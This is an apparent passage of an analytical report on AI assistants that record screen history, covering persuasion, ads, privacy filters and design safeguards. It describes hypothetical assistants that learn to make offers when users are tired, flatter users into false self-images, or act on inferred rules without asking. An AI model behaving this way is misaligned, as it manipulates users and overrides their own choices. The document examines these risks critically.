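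*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) trains software to search a person's past posts for whatever helps predict whether a comment will change their view. The useful characteristics vary from one discussion to the next, so a long record could be more useful for persuasion than a fixed profile, because software could pick out the relevant part each time. An experiment is still needed to test this, preferably with current models, which are much more capable than GPT-4.

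### Telling people what they "really" want

The evidence on self-image comes mainly from interviews in the Tempo trial. Sapkota and colleagues report that one participant compared reviewing Tempo's conclusions to having a therapist offer "a totally new insight". Another saw "one throughline throughout your life" connecting small activities. A third often felt at the end of a week that they had achieved little, and found it reassuring to see how much they had done.

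These benefits may be real, but Tempo prompts the model to look for an underlying pursuit, so the model will tend to find one even if the person has none. Sapkota and colleagues recommend treating strivings as interpretations and cite growing evidence that AI descriptions of people's values and identity can change how people see themselves, even when the descriptions are incomplete or flattering.

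Such a description can also become true because the person is told it. Suppose the assistant tells the person with the proposal that they really want to leave research and start a business. They don't, but the idea is flattering, and they spend an evening reading about business courses. The software records this as evidence and assigns the description a higher confidence. By the end of the month, the person may agree with it, and an accuracy test like those in the Stanford trials would count it as correct. To detect the influence, researchers would have to ask people about their aims before showing them any conclusions, and compare them with people who never saw any.

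False beliefs about someone's employer are hard to plant this way because the person knows the facts. False beliefs about their deeper aims are easier to plant, since people are often unsure what those aims are. No experiment seems to have measured how much a false belief about one's own aims can change what a person later does.

### What advertising adds

Ads give a company a reason to use what it knows about people to influence them. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called ads a "last resort" in May 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Last resort to reality*. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026.

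OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says ads appear only on the Free and Go plans. Computer History launched only on plans without ads, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches Computer History To Track App And Browsing Activities* (2026), so the people whose activity it logs don't currently see OpenAI's ads.

Ordinary chat memories can already influence ads. If users on the Free or Go plan have both memory and ad personalisation on, ChatGPT may use memories and recent chats to select an ad. According to OpenAI's help page, users can turn personalisation off, whereas Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) reports that they must first opt in. The procedure may vary by country.

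The memories a chatbot saves about its user can be intimate. *Scientists Looked Inside ChatGPT's Memory. What They Found Is Creepy*, from the newsletter americanlibertyreport, describes a study of 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users. About half contained psychological insights, such as insights into the user's desires, emotions or beliefs. ChatGPT had created 96% of the 2,050 memories without the user asking it to.

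Material from a screen history could reach the ad system indirectly, through past chats. Suppose a Pro subscriber asks what they did last week, and the answer quotes a Computer History memory file. If the subscriber later moves to the Free plan, that conversation is one of their past chats, and the help page describes no exception that would keep it out of the ad system.

OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers can't see chats or memories, and that ads won't appear near conversations about health or politics. It also says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. If OpenAI keeps these promises, nobody can pay to change the assistant's advice. Paid influence of that kind would be the most worrying form of manipulation, because the advice wouldn't be labelled as advertising.

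The promises still allow a well-timed ad. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that OpenAI selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes" and that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation. Cox (2026) bought ads to test the system for *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*. Advertisers can describe the conversations in which they want their ads to appear, and can upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers. They can target a list only if it matches at least 25,000 users, so this tool can't single out one person.

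Samantha Jacobson, who runs OpenAI's advertising partnerships, told a conference that "knowing who the person is, I think matters less" than what they are trying to do at that moment, according to Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers*. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says people often use ChatGPT while working towards a decision. If Jacobson is right, a screen history would be more valuable to advertisers than a demographic profile, because it records what people are trying to do even when they haven't asked the assistant about it. There is no sign that OpenAI plans to use Computer History for ads, but Altman changed his mind about advertising in less than two years.

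### Learning from what people accept

An assistant could become manipulative even if it carried no ads and nobody intended it. Coco, the desktop assistant that learns when to offer help, shows how this could happen. Shao and colleagues score an offer 1 if the user engages with it and 0 if they reject it, then adapt Coco to make decisions that score higher.

Suppose an assistant with this rule offers to write the next paragraph of the funding proposal 100 times in the morning and 100 times late at night. These numbers are invented:

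| Time of offer | Accepted | Accepted, and still welcome the next day | Accepted, then regretted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| Late at night | 80 | 20 | 60 |

The average score is 0.40 in the morning and 0.80 at night, so the assistant learns to make its offers at night. The morning offers do more good and cause far less regret, but the score doesn't count regret because the assistant records it before the regret comes. The assistant has no representation of tiredness, but it has learned to approach the user when they are least able to judge the offer. If the same rule also shaped the wording of offers, the assistant could learn to flatter or alarm people.

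There is no evidence that Coco manipulated its users, but its week-long trial wasn't designed to detect whether they later regretted accepting its offers. Coco's search for needs it missed doesn't correct for such regret. Shao and colleagues themselves warn that continual adaptation could reinforce undesirable habits or give too much weight to passing behaviour.

### Using the record to protect the user

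A screen history could also help people resist manipulation. Suppose a software company emails the user that a discount ends at midnight. The user may have forgotten that the company sent the same "last chance" on each of the previous three nights, but the assistant could find those emails and point them out. A short profile of the user's age and politics would not help with this.

Sapkota and colleagues suggest that a system with a record of someone's broader aims could detect when two aims conflict, or when the person is gradually neglecting one. Wei and colleagues, who warn about hidden sensing, also cite systems that use signs of stress to support people or help them cut down on problematic phone use. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, people whose chatbot had the survey profile ended the week more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people whose chatbot had no personal information,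 so personalisation doesn't necessarily make people more dependent on AI.

An assistant could also protect a long-term aim from a momentary impulse. Suppose a user decides on Sunday to stop sending work emails after nine at night, then writes an angry reply to Tom at eleven on Wednesday night. If they had asked the assistant to help them keep the rule, they would probably be glad of a suggestion to wait until morning. But an assistant that had only inferred the rule from a few quiet evenings, and held the email back without asking, would be overruling them based on a guess.

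### Who decides which aims count?

Sapkota and colleagues argue that the user should have the final say, and Tempo treats a user's corrections as constraints on its later conclusions. This is the right starting point, but it doesn't settle which wish to follow when a user's wishes conflict. A user who wants to break Sunday's rule on Wednesday may have a good reason, such as a deadline, or may just be angry. Shaikh and his advisers disagreed even about his ice cream. It seems reasonable for the assistant to give more weight to aims the user has stated or confirmed while calm, let them change their mind, and ask about their other aims.

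Others make much of the decision, though. Tempo's designers wrote the prompts that determine what counts as a striving, and Coco's designers decided that engagement counts as success. OpenAI decides when memories may influence an ad. On a work computer, an employer might prefer an assistant that protects the user's productivity over one that protects their evenings. A user who deletes "wants to leave research" from a memory file still can't change a training rule that counts a late-night click as proof that the offer helped.

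## Which design choices reduce the risks, and what do they cost?

The surest way to reduce the risks of a screen history is to record less, because nobody can steal, misread or exploit something the software never saved. The drawback is that the assistant can't find it when the user needs it. Other designs keep most of the record and try to make it safer by processing it on the user's computer, judging what the user would expect it to contain, or letting the user correct it. These keep the assistant more useful, but each helps with only some of the harms, and several depend on the user paying attention for months.

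### Filters for private windows, websites and card numbers

Recall and Computer History both skip private browser windows, so someone looking up a medical condition can keep it out of the record without changing any settings. This works only if the software detects that the window is private. According to Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall*, Recall can detect private windows in Edge, Chrome, Firefox and Opera, and in recent browsers built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome. Chipp.in warns that Recall ignores all the filters in unsupported browsers. Kaspersky reported in 2025 that Recall failed to detect private windows in Vivaldi, which is built on Chromium. Either Microsoft has fixed this since or the filter doesn't always work as described.

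Users can also block particular websites, but the block works only in the four named browsers and only while the site is in the tab they are viewing. According to Microsoft, a snapshot can still include traces of a blocked site, such as its name on another tab or in the browsing history, or a video from it in a news article. If the user blocks a clinic's website but leaves it open in a second tab, a snapshot of the funding proposal in the first tab could contain the clinic's name.

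Recall also looks for sensitive information such as card numbers and passwords, and if it detects any, it doesn't save the snapshot. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* describes a test of this filter in December 2024, on the preview version. The journalist Avram Piltch found that Recall left out the card details on the payment pages of two online shops. But it saved three other screens:

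- a card number, username and password in the text editor Notepad, with "Capital One Visa" written next to the number
- a loan application in PDF form, with a name, date of birth and Social Security number
- a web page Piltch had made himself, which explicitly asked for a credit card number

Five screens are too few to establish a success rate, and Piltch designed the last three to challenge the filter. But people do fill in PDF forms and keep passwords in text files. Kaspersky wrote in 2025, after the general release, that testers had reported many cases of confidential data getting past the filter. Microsoft promised to keep improving it, so the current version may do better on the same screens.

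Independent evidence was scarce for a long time. According to Pixel Envy's *Microsoft Is Bringing Recall Back to Windows*, Beaumont complained in April 2025 that nobody had published research on Recall in almost a year and that news articles had only repeated Microsoft's assurances.

A stricter filter would catch more but also produce more false alarms, and each false alarm removes everything else on the screen. If an invoice is open beside the proposal, the user could lose the snapshot they later search for. The setting that removes only a confidential window from a snapshot avoids this, but someone has to label the document as confidential first.

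### Naming what to block or what to allow

According to MindStudio, Computer History by default records every app except those on the user's exclude list. Users can instead choose an include-only list, which limits recording to the apps they name.

An app the user forgets to list is recorded under a blocklist but not under an allowlist. The MacStories reviewer started by excluding three password managers and expected to exclude more apps after seeing what the feature collected, by which time it would already have collected data from them. Recall's blocklist shows only programs already on the computer, so a user can't block one before installing it.

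With an include-only list, forgetting an app keeps it out of the record instead of exposing its contents. Suppose the person with the funding proposal allows only their word processor and Slack. The assistant can work out which draft they discussed with Priya, but it won't know that they emailed Tom or which grant rules they read on a website. For someone who mainly wants help with work, this seems a small loss for the protection. No published test seems to have measured how much less helpful this makes an assistant.

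Neither list separates conversations within an app. If a user allows Slack, the history can include both Priya's comments on the proposal and another colleague's message about a divorce. Computer History leaves out passwords that appear as dots, but it can record a password pasted into a chat because that appears as ordinary text.

### Keeping the processing on the computer

Local processing mainly protects the user from the company that makes the assistant, and from anyone who could get the data through that company, such as a court. It also takes computing power. The observer in Coco, the assistant that learns when to offer help, has to process a constant stream of screenshots on one machine, so Shao and colleagues found ways to reduce its workload.

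Coco discards screenshots that are nearly identical. It always keeps the first and last from a short stretch of activity, and compares each one in between with the last one it kept, using the mean squared error (MSE) of their colours:

MSE = average over all colour values of (new − old)²

Coco keeps a screenshot only if the MSE is above a threshold, which was 8,000 in one performance test. Colour values normally run from 0 to 255, so a pixel that changes from pure white to pure black has a squared error of 255² = 65,025. About an eighth of the screen would have to change that much to reach the threshold, and typing a few words changes far less. When Coco discards a screenshot, it attaches the user's clicks and typing to the next one it keeps.

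A language model can also reuse some of its earlier calculations when a new request begins with the same material, but duplicate images push those calculations out of memory. Discarding the duplicates raised the reusable share from 26.7% to 45.2% in a test on the DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop computer for AI. However, this can also remove brief, small changes. If a message from Priya pops up in a corner and vanishes before the last screenshot, Coco would probably never see it.

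Coco also postpones its learning, because reading the screen and answering the user come first. After a minute without activity, it can start correcting its earlier notes, but it waits for a longer break to run the full round of learning. If the user returns, Coco pauses the work and later resumes from the last saved point.

With these measures and some further speed-ups, a 9-billion-parameter model took 2.8 seconds on average to process a request on an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card. A larger model on the DGX Spark took 7.5 seconds on average, but one request in twenty took nearly 19 seconds or longer. The test grouped activity into stretches of at least 15 seconds, so if requests came 15 seconds apart, the larger model would still be processing its slowest ones when the next arrived.

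One consumer machine is enough, but it has to be powerful. Recall does less with its snapshots and runs on a laptop, yet Kaspersky writes that it can use up to 80% of the AI chip's capacity, especially during games, and drain the battery faster.

The earlier research systems didn't run entirely on the user's device. Shaikh and colleagues strongly recommend running a GUM on its owner's equipment, but in their trials the models ran on servers the research team controlled. Tempo kept its files on the user's Mac but sent the screenshots to Google's cloud. GUM's models were about eight times the size of the one in Coco's user trial. Nobody seems to have compared local and cloud models on the same person's screen history, so the loss in accuracy from using a local model is unknown.

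Local processing doesn't stop an infostealer, a partner with the password or an employer's software from reading the files afterwards. The record needs other protection against them, such as Recall's encryption. A local model can also treat a false claim on a web page as true, or learn to make its offers when the user is tired. Coco's observer passes its notes to a separate agent that carries out tasks and can search the whole memory. As with Screenpipe, part of the record leaves the computer if that agent uses a cloud model. Shao and colleagues warn that software like theirs could become a surveillance tool, and they want every deployment to require informed consent that the user can withdraw.

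### Judging by context

A filter for card numbers looks for the same kind of data on everyone's screen, whereas GUM's audit module is designed to assess whether the individual user would expect a piece of information to be in the record. The module is based on contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's account of privacy.

In Shaikh and colleagues' example, a computer science professor types his banking password. The module searches GUM's existing propositions and finds that he is careful with passwords and discusses money only with his wife or husband. A language model then answers five questions:

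1. Is the user disclosing anything new?
2. What type of information is it?
3. Whom is it about?
4. Who would receive it?
5. Should GUM receive it?

The answer to the last question is no, so GUM discards the observation before drawing any conclusions from it. An email about a conference would pass. The vision model has already transcribed the screen by this point, so the module limits what GUM stores but not what its models process. To filter out the professor's finances, GUM also has to store an inference about whom he discusses them with, which is itself rather private.

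The 18 people in the email trial could flag any proposition that violated their privacy preferences. They flagged 7 of 180, all of which had passed the audit. Two people accounted for five of the seven. One was a little surprised that GUM had named some of their friends. The other complained about the phishing email that GUM had wrongly treated as a real interest, which is more a problem of accuracy than of privacy. None of the propositions repeated a card number, phone number or address.

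A rate of 4% is low, but it doesn't show how much the module helped, because the trial had no version without the audit. The researchers also didn't report how much the audit blocked or whether any of that would have been useful. Sapkota and colleagues, who built a similar audit into Tempo, acknowledge that they didn't measure this either. Even at 4%, 1,000 propositions would include about 40 that the user didn't want recorded.

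One of the five Gumbo users wanted the module to apply a stricter standard than their own behaviour implied, and wanted its decisions to be open to inspection. The module had let GUM save inferences about sensitive topics because this person had viewed those topics and discussed them with others. That seems to misapply contextual integrity, because telling a friend about an illness follows the norms of friendship but doesn't imply that software may record it. A stricter module would presumably also discard more of what the assistant needs, such as the figures in the proposal's budget.

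Tempo runs a simpler check before its contextual audit. A text-recognition program on the Mac looks for text patterns such as card numbers and health record identifiers, and deletes any screenshot containing one before Tempo processes it further. This check might well have caught the card number in Notepad, because card numbers have the same form wherever they appear, but it wouldn't catch the message about a divorce.

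### Letting people correct the record

Tempo's users can rewrite a striving or an activity, move an activity to a different striving, merge two entries, or remove entries at any level, from a striving to a single action. They can also remove individual screenshots from the evidence. When the lead author removed the activity in which Tempo had mistaken administrative Slack messages for community-building, Tempo moved the underlying actions to an activity about research and merged two strivings into one. The software marks any wording the user has changed and, when it processes new screenshots, blocks updates that would alter that wording.

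Sapkota and colleagues had their 14 participants edit strivings in two views, in varied order. One view let them expand each striving into activities, then actions, then screenshots. The other showed only the raw screenshots for each striving. Participants rated each experience on seven scales from −3 to +3, including ease, control and transparency.

The view with levels scored 0.97 points higher overall than the screenshots. The largest difference was in transparency, at 2.14 points. 93% of participants found the view with levels transparent enough, compared with 43% for the screenshots. All 14 participants found the evidence in the view with levels useful, while 71% found the evidence in the screenshots useful.

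Better strivings may explain part of the difference, because the screenshot view used those from the most reduced version of Tempo. But people's behavior while editing supports the ratings. In the screenshot view, more than a third of their clicks were to browse the images, and they could often tell that a striving was wrong but not why. One said, "I don't know how to edit the goal based on what you've captured".

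Two participants still preferred the screenshots, one because that view was simpler and needed fewer clicks. Even some who liked the levels found that they took longer or showed too much. The test measured how editing felt in one laboratory session, not whether the corrections made Tempo's later conclusions more accurate.

### Will people keep checking?

An ordinary user would have to do this at home every week. Computer History can produce about 33,000 words of memory files in a busy working day. Reading them all at 240 words a minute would take more than two hours, so people will probably skim the titles or look only after something has gone wrong. Kaspersky advises checking Recall's captures a few times a week. The MacStories reviewer doubted that many people would even make the one click needed to pause Computer History during calls.

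The trials suggest that users soon stop paying attention to the software. Two of the five Gumbo participants sometimes forgot that it was processing their activity, and one of them had found it intimidating for about a day, then stopped caring. A participant in the Tempo trial forgot about the software entirely and asked about its privacy protections only afterwards. These people knew they were in a study, and it lasted a week or less. Customers who turned on a feature months ago are even less likely to have it in mind. Sapkota and colleagues call protections that depend on users taking an active role "brittle".

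One suggestion is to show people an entry only when the system is unsure or when two strivings conflict, and occasionally ask them to look again at old ones. Coco also reduces how much people have to read, by condensing its detailed rules into a short list of insights about the user. People are more likely to read a short list, but a mistaken rule is harder to spot once the rules are condensed.

### Deleting sooner

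A time limit on stored snapshots deletes old ones even if the user has forgotten about the recording. Recall's limits range from 30 to 180 days, so someone who copied the record once would get about a sixth as much history under the shortest limit as under the longest. Malware that stayed on the computer could get around the limit by copying new snapshots every day. With a 30-day limit, though, the user can't use Recall to find a web page from two months ago.

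When an assistant draws conclusions from screen history, what the software deletes matters as well as when. Computer History deletes its events within 48 hours but keeps the memory files. This removes the most detailed material, such as a reply the user typed and never sent, but also the evidence needed to check the conclusions in the memory files.

OpenAI could also let memory files expire, perhaps after a month, unless the user chose to keep one. A request like "Send the draft to whoever I was discussing it with" would work as well as before, since it depends on memories from that morning. The user would lose help with projects they return to after a long break.

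### Asking before acting on a guess

Deleting old records doesn't help if the assistant acts on a wrong inference about what the user wants. Gumbo's designers partly guard against this by not letting it take irreversible actions. After seeing a wedding invitation, it may look for places to rent a suit, but the user sees the results and decides whether to order one.

Asking about every guess would be unbearable, so an assistant needs a rule for when an interruption is worth it. Gumbo has one for its suggestions. A language model estimates the probability *p* that the user would value the suggestion, the benefit *B* if they do, the cost *F* of interrupting for nothing, and the cost *M* of staying silent when the suggestion would have helped. Interrupting is the better choice when

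*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *F* > −*p* × *M*

which simplifies to

*p* > *F* / (*B* + *F* + *M*)

With invented values of 5 for *B*, 4 for *F* and 1 for *M*, Gumbo should interrupt if *p* is above 40%. If the user is concentrating and *F* rises to 14, the threshold becomes 70%. All four numbers are the model's own estimates, which is a weakness of this method. Too many suggestions still got through at times, so the researchers had to limit Gumbo to one a minute.

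A similar rule could decide when to ask "Are you planning to leave research?" before the assistant starts acting as if the answer were yes. Nobody seems to have tested this with inferred goals. Asking would probably prevent some serious misreadings, but a confirmed goal is worth more than a guess to an advertiser, an employer or a thief. The goal can also go out of date, and software that protects the user's corrections, as Tempo does, will keep it until the user changes it.

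### Recording only on request

ChatGPT's Appshot feature captures one window when the user presses both Command keys. There is no background record to steal, and an employer or partner could find only what the user chose to put in a chat. OpenAI gives the example of sharing a Slack thread and asking what people decided in it. But the user has to find the thread first, so Appshot doesn't help someone who can't remember whom they discussed a draft with.

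Sapkota and colleagues suggest that future systems could rely less on screen capture and more on data the user permits them to take from the apps themselves. An assistant connected to Slack could look for the conversation with Priya when asked, without recording the rest of the morning. But it would have no record of what the user had been editing in another program, and the connection might give it access to years of messages.

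An include-only list with a short time limit is probably the best compromise for someone who wants help with current work, because both keep working when the user stops paying attention. People who handle other people's secrets have more reason to share single windows. Kaspersky advises lawyers and doctors, among others, to avoid Recall or remove it completely. Removing it is safer than switching it off, since anyone who knows the PIN can switch it back on.

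| Choice | Harms it reduces | Harms it leaves | Evidence | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private windows and exclude lists | Theft and snooping, for the excluded material | Exposure of anything the user forgets to exclude | Known gaps in some browsers and in tab names | Very little |
| Include-only list | Theft, snooping and planted memories from all other apps | Exposure of private material inside allowed apps | Untested | Help with everything not on the list |
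| Filter for card numbers and passwords | Financial theft | Exposure of private messages; wrong conclusions | Missed three of five screens in December 2024 | Snapshots lost to false alarms |
| Local processing | Access by the provider, and by courts through it | Malware, snooping at home, planted memories, manipulation | Coco ran on one consumer machine | Money for hardware; perhaps some accuracy |
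| Audit by context | Unwanted inferences | Theft of what passes; manipulation | People flagged 7 of 180 propositions; no comparison | Unknown |
| Editing tools | False conclusions | Theft; harm done before the correction | 14 people rated levels above raw screenshots | Time and attention |
| Short retention | One-off theft and snooping in old records | Continuous copying; recent mistakes | Follows from the design | Help with older work |
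| Asking about inferred goals | Actions based on a misreading | Theft and surveillance | Untested | Uninterrupted time |
| Capture on request | Theft, surveillance and accidental recording of other people | Hostile text in a window the user shares | Follows from the design | Help with finding earlier work |
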